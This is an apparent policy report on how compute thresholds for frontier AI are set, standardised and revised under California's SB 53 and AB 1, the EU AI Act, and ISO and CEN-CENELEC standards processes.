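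Sacks is right about the compute figure alone. A chip with a peak of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, running at 40% utilisation, needs about 6.9 million hours to perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, the run would cost about $14 million, which many startups can raise. But a startup with $40 million in sales and a research budget of $100 million would be exempt under Anthropic's framework however much compute it used, because it would meet neither financial test.

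His objection would be stronger if the bill placed some duties on every developer above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, as SB 53 does above 10<sup>26</sup>. It would also grow stronger over time if Congress never adjusted the dollar amounts for inflation or industry growth. Even so, a company with $500 million in AI revenue is not small by most standards.

The claim that 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP is 100 times below the frontier now looks wrong, given Anthropic's training totals. A leading model trained with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP is only five times above that level, and a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> would miss it. On present evidence, a low compute threshold with a size condition covers the leading developers better than a high threshold without one, and it spares small companies at least as well.

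### Revenue, spending, users and capability

The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned from experts after vetoing SB 1047, sorts possible thresholds by what they measure: the developer, the cost of making the model, the model's properties, or its impact once people use it. The report describes compute as the most attractive cost measure for now, but says it works best in combination with other measures. It cautions against rules based only on company size, since a new firm with few staff can build an important model while a large, established one may do little with AI.

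Revenue is easy to check because companies already keep audited accounts, but it is only weakly connected with risk. A laboratory with $2 billion from investors and nothing on sale could train a model with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and owe only SB 53's basic duties. California counts gross revenue, including that of affiliates, so a carmaker that trained one very large model would have the heavier duties because of its car sales. Anthropic's version counts only revenue from AI.

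A threshold based on research and development spending can cover laboratories without products, which a revenue threshold would miss. Under Anthropic's proposal, the carmaker would be exempt if it earned little from AI and spent less than $1 billion a year on AI research, while the laboratory would be covered if it spent more than that. However, companies have some freedom in what they label as research, and a regulator would need to define AI spending to include salaries, chips and rented computing.

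SB 1047 paired its compute threshold with a training-cost criterion, which weakens as computing gets cheaper. Under the same assumptions as before, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations costs about $139 million at $2 per chip-hour but only $97 million at $1.40. A modest fall in rental prices would have removed that model from the bill's coverage without any change in its compute or abilities.

User numbers come closer to measuring exposure. If a chatbot gives bad medical advice, the harm depends heavily on whether ten thousand or a hundred million people rely on it, though a model that could help design a weapon may do great harm with only one user. A model has no users before release, so this criterion can only add duties later. The EU uses it this way, as one of several grounds for designating a model below the compute threshold. California's legislators considered a weaker provision for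 SB 53, under which the attorney general would have reported on dangerous smaller developers and waited for the legislature to act, but they dropped it.

Capability tests are the most direct criterion, and the US government has already acted on evidence of capability without a compute threshold. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a restricted release to Mythos, a model reported to have found thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. According to CSIS, the government issued an export control directive on 12 June that barred people who were not US citizens from using Mythos and its sister model Fable. Officials could respond to what the models did, and the directive's scope was clear because it named two products. But other developers could not have known in advance whether their own models would be restricted next. A law based on capability would have to state which tests count and who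 runs them.

Another approach is to regulate the company as a whole once it qualifies. Anthropic's criteria partly do this, since they define a covered developer rather than a covered model. A developer that trained a large teacher model in-house could not escape such a rule by selling only a smaller model distilled from it. The rule could also cover internal security and experiments, which no single model's compute total reflects. However, a large developer may release dozens of small models that carry little risk, so the rule would need a further test to decide which models deserve a full evaluation. Training compute is an obvious candidate for that test.

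## How do ISO and European standards bodies handle a proposed compute threshold?

Standards bodies could fairly easily adopt a method for counting training compute, or a requirement to record it. They would probably not adopt a fixed number of FLOP above which a model counts as higher risk, because the international standards on AI risk leave risk criteria to each organisation, and a European standard that supports the AI Act cannot change a figure in the Act.

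### Why the ISO standards leave criteria open

ISO/IEC 23894 adapts the general guidelines of ISO 31000 to AI. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and checks an organisation uses to control its AI work. It requires organisations to establish criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, but gives no values for those criteria.

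ISO leaves organizations to set their own risk criteria because it defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. A bank that worries about wrong credit decisions and a laboratory that worries about stolen weights have different objectives, so no single limit would suit both. Leaving the criteria open also lets the same standard work in every country and industry. Auditors can check that a company has set criteria and applied them, and they don't have to decide how much risk society should bear. But a company with lenient criteria may still pass the audit.

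One of the controls in the annex to ISO/IEC 42001 is to document the computing resources that an AI system uses, though an organisation can leave a control out if it justifies the omission. The closest thing to a standard on training compute is ISO/IEC TS 42112, which is listed in NISO's *New and Emerging Specs Standards July 2026* (2026), but it gives guidance on making model training more efficient, not on risk.

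### A proposal at the international committee

SC 42, part of a joint committee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission, is responsible for international AI standards. Its members are national standards bodies, such as BSI in the United Kingdom and DIN in Germany. An individual, such as the independent researcher who wrote to NIST in 2022, cannot expect a vote on a proposal sent directly to SC 42. Individuals have to work through a national body, usually by joining its AI committee, or through an organisation with liaison status, which can take part but not vote.

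A national body that wanted models above a stated training compute to be treated as higher risk could propose a new standard. Member countries would then vote on whether to start the project, and enough of them would have to promise to provide experts. Since October 2026, ISO committees have also had to align new proposals with their strategic plans, according to JSA's *TMB Communiqué No. 82* (2026), a Japanese edition of a notice from ISO's management board.

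Commenting on an existing draft is usually simpler. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that SC 42 has approved a project on evaluating large language models, ISO/IEC 26200. It is due to cover testing methods and risk management, so a compute proposal would fit there.

After a project starts, a working group of experts writes a draft and the committee circulates it to the member countries. Each country returns its comments on a standard form, which has columns for the clause, the type of comment, the reason for a change, the exact new wording and the committee's decision. If a country only asks the committee to "consider compute", the editor has no wording to insert.

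The committee circulates further drafts until it reaches consensus. For ISO, consensus means that no important group still firmly opposes a substantial part of the text, even if some members would have preferred something else. A fixed compute figure would be vulnerable at this stage because countries whose companies train the largest models would have a commercial reason to resist it, and others could fairly ask for evidence that risk rises at that number.

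The draft then goes to a formal 12-week vote. According to a handbook for committee staff (ISO, 2020), it passes if at least two-thirds of the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative. A minority can therefore block a text that most countries support. For example, if 30 participating members vote and 22 are in favour, the draft meets the first condition with 73% but fails the second, because the eight negative votes are 27% of the total. If five other ISO members also vote in favour, the negative share drops to 23% and the draft passes.

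### The European committee and its mandate

CEN and CENELEC, whose members are the national bodies of 34 countries, set European standards for general and electrotechnical subjects respectively. Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, adopts some of SC 42's standards and writes others itself to support EU law, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence*.

JTC 21 develops standards for the AI Act under a request from the European Commission. The Commission issued the first version in May 2023 and replaced it with its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025). The new request covers standards for high-risk AI systems in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. It does not cover general-purpose models, so standards on their providers' duties would need a separate request. None of the JTC 21 drafts that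 ETUC described in February 2026 sets out those duties.

Energy is also missing from the ten areas, although Article 40(2) of the Act requires the Commission to request standards on resource performance. Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's quality and standards portal, lists a published JTC 21 technical report on environmentally sustainable AI. Technical reports provide information but do not set requirements.

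Within JTC 21, a working group drafts the text and the committee holds an internal ballot. When two drafts reached that ballot in June 2025, ETUC's task force met to agree on joint comments and sent them to the working group, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act*. A group that wanted a compute threshold in the text could also submit comments. The project editor proposes an answer to each comment. Commenters who disagree can ask for reconsideration, and the working group discusses their requests.

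The Commission sees the draft before the public enquiry opens. Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that countries then have 12 weeks to vote and comment, and that liaison organisations may also comment. Members of the public can comment through their national body.

A draft passes only if enough national members vote for it and those members represent enough of the population. Germany, France, Italy and Spain together have more than half of the EU's population. If all four opposed a compute clause, it would lack a majority by population even if every other EU country supported it.

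The draft of the quality management standard EN 18286 failed both tests at enquiry in January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments. The working group scheduled a five-day meeting in London in March for the reconsideration requests. If it had discussed every comment there, working eight hours a day, it would have had less than two minutes for each. Most comments cannot get a long discussion, so the editor's proposed answer matters a great deal.

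### Acceptable risk in the draft European standard

The draft most relevant to compute is prEN 18228 ("prEN" marks a draft European standard). CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the enquiry version of prEN 18228, requires providers of AI systems to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

The European draft covers harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Unlike the ISO standards, it expressly excludes risks that organisations face themselves. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, deals with risks to an organisation's objectives, which can include lost revenue or a damaged reputation. Like the AI Act, the draft defines risk by the probability and severity of harm.

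This difference has already kept one international standard from being used to support the Act. In its February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission said it had considered ISO/IEC 42001 for the Act's quality management duty. It found the standard unsuitable because its concept of risk and overall aim were too different from the Act's. JTC 21 still put ISO/IEC 42001 to a vote as a European standard, but not as one that would support the Act.

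Under prEN 18228, a provider first writes a policy for setting its risk criteria. It needs criteria for each risk that remains after safeguards and for all the remaining risks together, and an annex covers the evidence for those criteria. The provider would have to choose and justify its own figures, such as the recruitment tool's one-percentage-point limit in the earlier example, because the standard would not supply any.

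### A compute comment on the draft

A comment during the enquiry might have looked like this. The entries are invented, including the decision.

| Part of the form | Entry |
|---|---|
| Clause | 6.2.3, on identifying the system's characteristics related to risks |
| Type | Technical |
| Justification | Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, so a system built on one may have abilities that its provider has not tested. |
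| Proposed wording | "The provider shall treat an AI system as higher risk if it contains a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP." |
| Committee's decision | Not accepted. The Act classifies systems by use. |

The committee would have good reasons for that decision. The Commission's request bars standards from contradicting the Act's definitions, purpose or scope, and a second class of "higher-risk" systems based on compute would be hard to reconcile with the Act's classification by use. The request also describes harmonised standards as technology-neutral and performance-based, whereas training compute measures an input to a model. Many providers also buy their models from other companies, so they may not know how much compute the training used.

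The proposal has one advantage under the Commission's rules because training compute is at least a property of the model. The checklist that officials use to review standards favours requirements on the product over requirements on the company and its resources, so a revenue test like California's would fail it.

A second version could avoid most objections by using compute only to guide testing: "Where the provider knows the training compute of a model in the system, it shall take this into account when deciding how thoroughly to test for reasonably foreseeable misuse." The committee might still find this too specific, since the clause could equally mention the model's tools or number of users.

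Requiring providers to set their own triggers would be easier still. Providers would define in advance which changes to a system trigger a new risk assessment, and the standard could list a large increase in the underlying model's training compute as an example.

### What a standard can fix

A documentation duty would need the least new law, because Annex IV of the Act already requires providers of high-risk systems to record the computational resources they used. A standard could specify how to record them, for instance as a total in FLOP with the estimation method and a margin of error. If suppliers disclosed their figures, buyers could then compare them.

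SC 42 could also write a method for counting compute, which would settle questions such as whether to include rejected synthetic data. Companies and governments outside the EU could adopt it, and it could add detail to California's one-sentence counting rule. JTC 21 could then adopt the method as a European standard. It was less free to start such a project itself because, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), it had paused new work unrelated to the Commission's request until the requested drafts had been through enquiry.

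In the EU, though, a counting standard would not replace the Commission's rules on what counts towards the 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP threshold. If the standard left out synthetic data and the Commission's guidelines included it, a provider that relied on the standard could fail to notify the Commission when required.

Neither body can change the 10<sup>25</sup> figure. A harmonised standard is a European standard whose reference the Commission has published in the EU's Official Journal, and companies that follow it are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. That presumption concerns how a provider fulfils its duties, while the Act determines who has them. If JTC 21 published a standard with a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, a company that trained a model with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would still have to notify the Commission.

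The Commission would also be unlikely to cite such a standard. Seven of its officials observe JTC 21 without voting or drafting, and the Commission reviews each finished text before deciding whether to publish the reference. Even after publication, the European Parliament or a member state can object, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the reference.

### Where the drafts stood in December 2026

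EN 18286 is the first standard written to support the AI Act, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). After the enquiry failed, a revised text went to a formal vote that closed on 11 June 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence*. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) dates the standard's adoption to 12 July and its publication in the Official Journal to 14 October. The standard took legal effect just under a year after the enquiry began.

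The risk management standard was further behind. Its 12-week ballot opened on 7 May, according to the Serbian standards body's project page (ISS, *naSRPS EN 18228:2026*, 2026), so it would have ended on 30 July. DIN (2026) took comments on a German and English edition from 11 September to 11 November. By early December, CEN and CENELEC did not appear to have published the ballot result or a final standard. The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, which leaves little time for major changes.

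CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. If a draft passes its enquiry, the organisations skip the formal vote and keep the technical comments for the next version. A sound proposal to add a compute clause to prEN 18228, made during the enquiry, could therefore wait years for an answer if the draft passed, but a failed vote would force the working group to revise the text, as happened with EN 18286.

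### Slowness, industry influence and closed records

The standards missed their original deadline and then the next one, 31 August 2025. The delay was one reason the European Union postponed the Act's high-risk rules in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus.

CEN and CENELEC responded by using the accelerated procedure and a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The law firm CMS reports that several members of the technical committee warned this could undermine consensus. Consensus among dozens of countries takes time, and a shorter procedure saves time mainly by giving people fewer chances to object. But delay is a particular problem for a compute threshold, because efficiency gains could make the figure out of date before the standard is published.

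Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large technology companies dominated the work. The Commission replied that standards need industry's technical knowledge, and that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. That figure comes from a survey of the committee's members. ETUC reports that 146 of the 195 eligible people answered it and cautions that the results may not be representative.

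Headcount is also a limited measure of influence, because a company can pay an employee to attend every meeting while a charity may send someone for a few hours a month. The EU tries to compensate with grants, which average €1.37 million a year for the consumer organisation ANEC and €366,000 for ETUC across all their standards work. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller companies, leads the working group responsible for prEN 18228. The environmental coalition ECOS is a natural supporter of reporting on computing and energy, but the Commission says it mostly monitors the AI work without taking an active part.

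The complaint about secrecy is harder to answer. JTC 21 shares its minutes and participant list only internally. In an inquiry letter, the European Ombudsman quotes the Commission's explanation that personal data protection and copyright prevent wider release. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it held no documents showing which employers or clients the experts represented. It also argued that drafts have no legal effect until the Commission cites the finished standard, so the public's right to see standards that form part of EU law does not yet apply to drafts.

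The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision of 25 November, found no maladministration. The Ombudsman accepted that the Commission reviews standards properly before approving them, but encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more openness.

Because of these rules, outsiders cannot readily learn whether anyone has proposed a compute threshold to SC 42 or JTC 21, or why a committee turned it down. NIST at least published the names of its commenters. The free preview of prEN 18228 does not mention training compute, and DIN charges at least €173.40 for the full draft.

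### How the Code of Practice was different

For general-purpose models, the Commission used a faster and more open process. Its AI Office invited companies, academics, civil society groups and other interested parties to apply, and nearly a thousand took part in the first meeting in September 2024. The AI Office appointed 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs to write the code of practice. They published three drafts for participants' comments and finished in July 2025, a little over nine months after the first meeting.

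Participants did not vote on the text of the code. Someone who wanted the code to include compute had to persuade the chairs, who could accept a good argument from one academic or reject one that hundreds of participants supported. No group of countries could block the result, and the final code lets companies use training compute as one way to decide when to test a model. But participants who lost an argument could not force a revision by voting, and the companies that would have to follow the code met the chairs in separate workshops.

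The code is also weaker than a harmonised standard, because following it does not create a legal presumption of compliance. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the Commission has endorsed the code. The Act lets the Commission go further and give the code "general validity" across the EU through an implementing act. In February 2026, the Ombudsman opened an inquiry, asking the Commission to explain that choice and respond to concerns about energy reporting, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act* (2026).

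## How is a compute threshold changed once it is in law?

The European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold itself unless Parliament or the Council objects. In California, a state department can only recommend a change, and the Legislature has to pass a new law. Neither threshold appears to have changed by early December 2026, but on 7 December California legislators introduced a bill that would lower the state's threshold from 10<sup>26</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

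### The EU's delegated acts

Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary for it to "reflect the state of the art". The Commission does this by delegated act, a legal instrument for amending specified parts of an EU law. The article gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of relevant developments but sets no timetable.

Commission staff draft the act and consult experts named by the member states. The Commission normally publishes the draft for four weeks of public comment. It then adopts the act and sends it to Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. Each has three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three. The act enters into force if neither objects in that time, or earlier if both tell the Commission that they won't object.

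Either Parliament or the Council can stop the act by objecting. Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object, or 361 of 720, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against objecting. The Council needs a qualified majority. Neither can amend the figure. If the Commission chose 10<sup>26</sup> and most members of Parliament preferred 3 × 10<sup>25</sup>, they could only reject the act and hope the Commission proposed a lower figure. Either institution can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt such acts.

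The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, supplies evidence, such as the study it commissioned from Erben and colleagues on how to count compute, but has no vote. The Act's scientific panel advises the AI Office on which models to classify as having systemic risk and helps develop ways to test them. The AI Office could reasonably ask the panel whether 10<sup>25</sup> is still the right threshold, but the Commission can amend it without the panel's agreement.

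As of early December 2026, the Commission did not appear to have proposed or adopted a delegated act on the threshold. It could have been preparing one without public notice, because it normally publishes a draft only when the comment period opens.

### Requests to raise the EU threshold

Before the rules applied, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an unsigned 2025 industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, asked the Commission to speed up a delegated act and raise the threshold to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. It called the existing threshold "too blunt" and argued that it would cover models less capable than those lawmakers had intended to cover.

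The evidence for raising the threshold from 10<sup>25</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> was weak. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (February 2025) listed OpenAI's o1, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's Large 2 among the models above 10<sup>25</sup> by Epoch AI's estimates, and noted that all three were commonly viewed as frontier models. Under the higher threshold, the presumption of systemic risk would probably no longer have applied to any of them, since the first model above 10<sup>26</sup> on Epoch AI's list is Grok 3, released that month.

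Anthropic's training totals for 2026 are stronger evidence against the threshold requested in the industry paper. Some of the leading Claude models would have fallen below it, so the Commission would have had to find and designate them one at a time.

The timetable was also unrealistic. The paper asked for the change ideally before 2 August 2025, but it described the Code of Practice, due on 2 May, as already late, so less than three months remained. The act could have taken effect in time only if Parliament and the Council had both given up part of their objection period.

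The paper also proposed a capability test as an optional alternative to the compute threshold. If providers could choose between them, the option would only reduce coverage, because a company with a large but mediocre model would choose the capability test and a company with a small but excellent one would choose compute. The paper acknowledged that benchmarks were not yet reliable enough to provide legal certainty on their own.

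It also asked the Commission to ignore compute used to generate synthetic data, and to drop a draft rule that added a modifier's compute to that of the original model. It argued that the draft rule could make a small firm responsible for a systemic-risk model after a trivial change, and that the firm might avoid minor safety improvements as a result. The Commission kept private synthetic data in the count for the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold but replaced the draft rule on modifications with the one-third rule. It did both through guidelines, which Parliament and the Council cannot veto. A new counting rule can matter as much as a new threshold to a developer just above or below 10<sup>25</sup>.

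### California's yearly review

SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to recommend to the Legislature every year whether and how to update the definitions that contain the law's compute and revenue thresholds. The first report is due by 1 January 2027. The Legislature does not have to follow the recommendations.

Earlier bills would have given officials more power. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have required the Government Operations Agency to update the definition of a covered model by regulation every year from 2027, subject to a board's approval. An early version of SB 53 would have let the state's attorney general update the definition of a large developer, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. Legislators had removed that power by September 2025 as one of several concessions to the bill's opponents, according to a later Assembly analysis.

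That leaves the yearly report, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a US think tank, describes as the law's response to the possibility that efficiency gains will put more capable and riskier models below 10<sup>26</sup>. In the law's findings, the California Legislature also accepts that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may become dangerous, and that the state may then need more legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

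The Department accepted comments from anyone for its first report through an online form until 1 June 2026. It must take stakeholders' input into account, but SB 53 does not require it to answer each submission. The Department told contributors that it might publish their comments under their names, but by early December it did not appear to have released the comments or its report.

The comments also predate some of the best evidence. Anthropic disclosed its training totals on 4 December, six months after the form closed. The Department can still use the disclosure, because SB 53 requires it to assess recent developments as well as the comments.

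### Applying the statutory tests

The Department must weigh stakeholder input, alignment with federal and international thresholds, the simplicity of the definition, whether developers can tell in advance if the law covers them, and whether outsiders can verify this. The definition should also serve its purpose of covering models at the frontier.

| Test | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Capability-based definition |
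|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | No federal law to match | No federal law to match, but the same figure as the EU and Anthropic's federal proposal | No federal law to match, but close to the EU's underlying legal test |
| Known in advance | Yes, but many leading runs may be near the line | Yes, and leading runs are probably well above it | Only as a forecast |
| Simplicity | One number, with a vague counting rule | The same | Needs agreed tests, scores and token budgets |
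| External verification | Difficult for many leading models | Easier for leading models | Good after release, poor before |
| Covers the frontier | Misses some leading models | Probably covers them, with some weaker ones | Yes, if the tests are good |

The alignment test currently has little to apply to. SB 53 refers to thresholds in "international standards or federal law, guidance, or regulations". The ISO standards contain no compute figure, President Trump revoked the executive order that contained one, and Congress has not replaced it. The laws of New York, South Korea and the EU are neither federal law nor, strictly, international standards, though the Department could treat them as relevant developments. These laws also differ from one another, and CSIS lists the size of covered models among the main differences in scope between frontier AI laws. If Congress adopted a definition, the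 Department would have to align with it as far as SB 53's purposes allowed.

A developer can estimate compute before training under either threshold, but a mistake matters more when many models are close to the threshold. A planned run of 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP is clearly above 10<sup>25</sup>, but whether the model will exceed 10<sup>26</sup> depends on how much reinforcement learning the company later adds, because California counts that compute too. An extra 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would take it over. The revenue condition is easier to settle, because a company's accounts for one calendar year determine its status for the whole of the next year.

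Outsiders can also check more easily whether a frontier model is above the lower threshold. If an outside estimate of 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> could be wrong by a factor of three either way, the true total lies between about 7 × 10<sup>25</sup> and 6 × 10<sup>26</sup>. The model must be above 10<sup>25</sup>, but outsiders can't tell whether it is above 10<sup>26</sup>. For smaller companies' models, the lower threshold would be the harder one to check, because those models are more likely to be close to it.

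Once a model is released, its capability is easier to verify than its training compute, because anyone with access can test the model, while the training records stay with the developer. But test results come too late for duties that start before or during training, and outsiders cannot test a model that a company keeps in-house.

Of the three definitions, the lower threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP works best. A capability test describes the frontier more directly, but a company could not know early enough whether it was covered. The 10<sup>25</sup> threshold still misses some models of concern. The Carnegie Endowment mentions DeepSeek's models, which US government testers found far easier to hijack than similar American ones. DeepSeek-V3, the base for several of them, has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, its training took about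 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a third of the threshold.

### The November report and the December bill

In addition to the Department's review, California released *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* on 18 November 2026, which the Government Operations Agency prepared with outside experts under an executive order from September. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises its recommendations, which include baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing during training, development and deployment, and state power to shut down dangerous models in an emergency. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input.

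The Governor's summary does not mention compute, so it contains no argument for the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold or warning against relying on compute alone. Standards for every company would make the threshold less important, because even small developers would have some duties regardless of how much compute they used. For independent testing during training, however, the state would still need a trigger, such as planned compute, to choose which runs to test.

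The report also recommends wider incident reporting. According to Mission Local, a state official told legislators in August that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

*Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation in January. Legislators introduced a bill, AB 1, before then. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the bill, by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, as a tougher SB 53 with outside evaluators placed inside companies and a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. AB 1 puts the November recommendations into effect and in places goes beyond them, but it still uses compute to decide whom the law covers. The Department may therefore deliver its first report on the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold while a bill to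 replace that figure is already under discussion.

Congress could override both. According to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), a bipartisan discussion draft would override state laws on AI model development for three years, but nobody has formally introduced it.

People disagree about how much a state should change its law before it has better evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, warns that acting too early can entrench ineffective rules, while waiting can leave the public exposed. It counts the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape for years how California manages AI risk. It also treats SB 53 mainly as a way to gather evidence for later policy. That purpose favours correcting the threshold early, because a law that misses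 some of the best models collects too little information about the ones that matter most.

### Raising or lowering the figure

The industry paper called for raising the EU's threshold, while AB 1 would lower California's. Supporters of either change could say it keeps pace with technology, but whether a threshold should go up or down depends on what it is for.

A threshold meant to catch a particular dangerous ability has to fall as training methods improve. At the sixfold annual gain estimated earlier, an ability that took 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in December 2023 would take about 5 × 10<sup>22</sup> three years later. That is below the 10<sup>23</sup> figure at which the Commission starts to treat models as general-purpose. The estimate is uncertain over so long a period, but even a threshold that fell much more slowly would soon cover more models than a regulator could examine.

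If the purpose is to catch the leading models, the threshold should follow the compute that leading developers use. Both laws support this approach, since the AI Act compares models with "the most advanced" ones and SB 53 directs the Department to keep its definition at the frontier. In 2025, when forecasters expected ever larger training runs, this was a reasonable argument for raising the EU's threshold. But Anthropic's totals suggest that many leading models still fall between 10<sup>25</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup>, which is a reason to keep the EU's threshold and lower California's.

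### Procedure against pace

SB 53 gives a rough idea of how long a change takes in California. Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California’s AI Safety Law* notes that Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. It took effect in January 2026. On the same schedule, a bill passed in 2027 would apply from January 2028. For the EU, the table assumes six months of drafting and one month of public comment before the objection period. The last two columns give the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed capability falls while the change is being made.

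| Procedure | Months | At sixfold a year | At threefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, objection period alone | 3 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| EU, from first draft | 10 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| EU, with the extension | 13 | 7.0 | 3.3 |
| California, from the Department's report to a new law | 12 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| California, from the close of comments to a new law | 19 | 17 | 5.7 |

Neither procedure is hopelessly slow. If the Commission started promptly, it could finish one amendment in the roughly 15 months that a tenfold fall takes at the faster rate. The larger delay is likely to come before the procedure begins, because no rule requires the Commission to open a draft or California's Legislature to vote on a recommendation.

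Once the Commission has adopted a delegated act changing the EU threshold, the change takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects, whereas California's threshold stays the same unless the legislature changes it.

### Automatic adjustment, expiry and discretion

A law could avoid some of these delays by adjusting its own figures. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* would have raised its dollar amounts with inflation every year, rounded to the nearest $100. Unlike inflation, algorithmic efficiency has no official index. If a law lowered its compute threshold threefold a year and efficiency actually improved sixfold a year, the threshold would be four times too high after two years. Developers would know their obligations well in advance, but those obligations would rest on the wrong figure. A formula also fixes the direction of change,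 so one written in 2025 on the assumption that frontier training runs would keep growing would have been a mistake.

An expiry date forces legislators to look at the figure again, but the effect of a lapse depends on what applies afterwards. If the EU's presumption lapsed, the Act's capability test would remain and the Commission could still designate models. If California's definition of a frontier model lapsed, its duties would have nothing to apply to. Under Executive Order 14110, by contrast, 10<sup>26</sup> was to apply until officials replaced it, and they never did. A safer expiry clause for California would lower the threshold to 10<sup>25</sup> on a stated date unless the Legislature chose another figure.

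Regulators who have discretion over a threshold can respond to evidence that no formula anticipates. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, would let a new commission adjust its compute threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> by regulation. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), which advises California's Legislature, describes a proposed measure that would also have a commission define a capability threshold. SB 27, a bill introduced on 7 December, would let the government change limits on AI development over time, according to Mowshowitz. However, this discretion means that a company planning next year's training run cannot be sure which rules will apply to it, and a regulator under political pressure can loosen a threshold as easily as tighten it.

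The EU's arrangement handles this trade-off best. The Commission can act without a new law, elected politicians can stop it, and companies see the new figure at least a few months before it applies. Its weakness is that, unlike California's, it sets no timetable for reviewing the figure. Requiring the Commission to publish a reasoned decision every year, even if it leaves the figure unchanged, would fix that with little extra work.

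Legal certainty also depends on how a change treats existing models. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as anyone who "has trained" a frontier model. If legislators lowered the threshold far enough without changing this definition, a company whose largest model was trained in 2024 with 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would immediately become a frontier developer. Legislators could exempt old models that the company no longer offers or develops further, and give everyone else notice before the new threshold applies. At the faster rate of progress, the compute needed for a given capability would fall about 2.4-fold during a six-month notice period.
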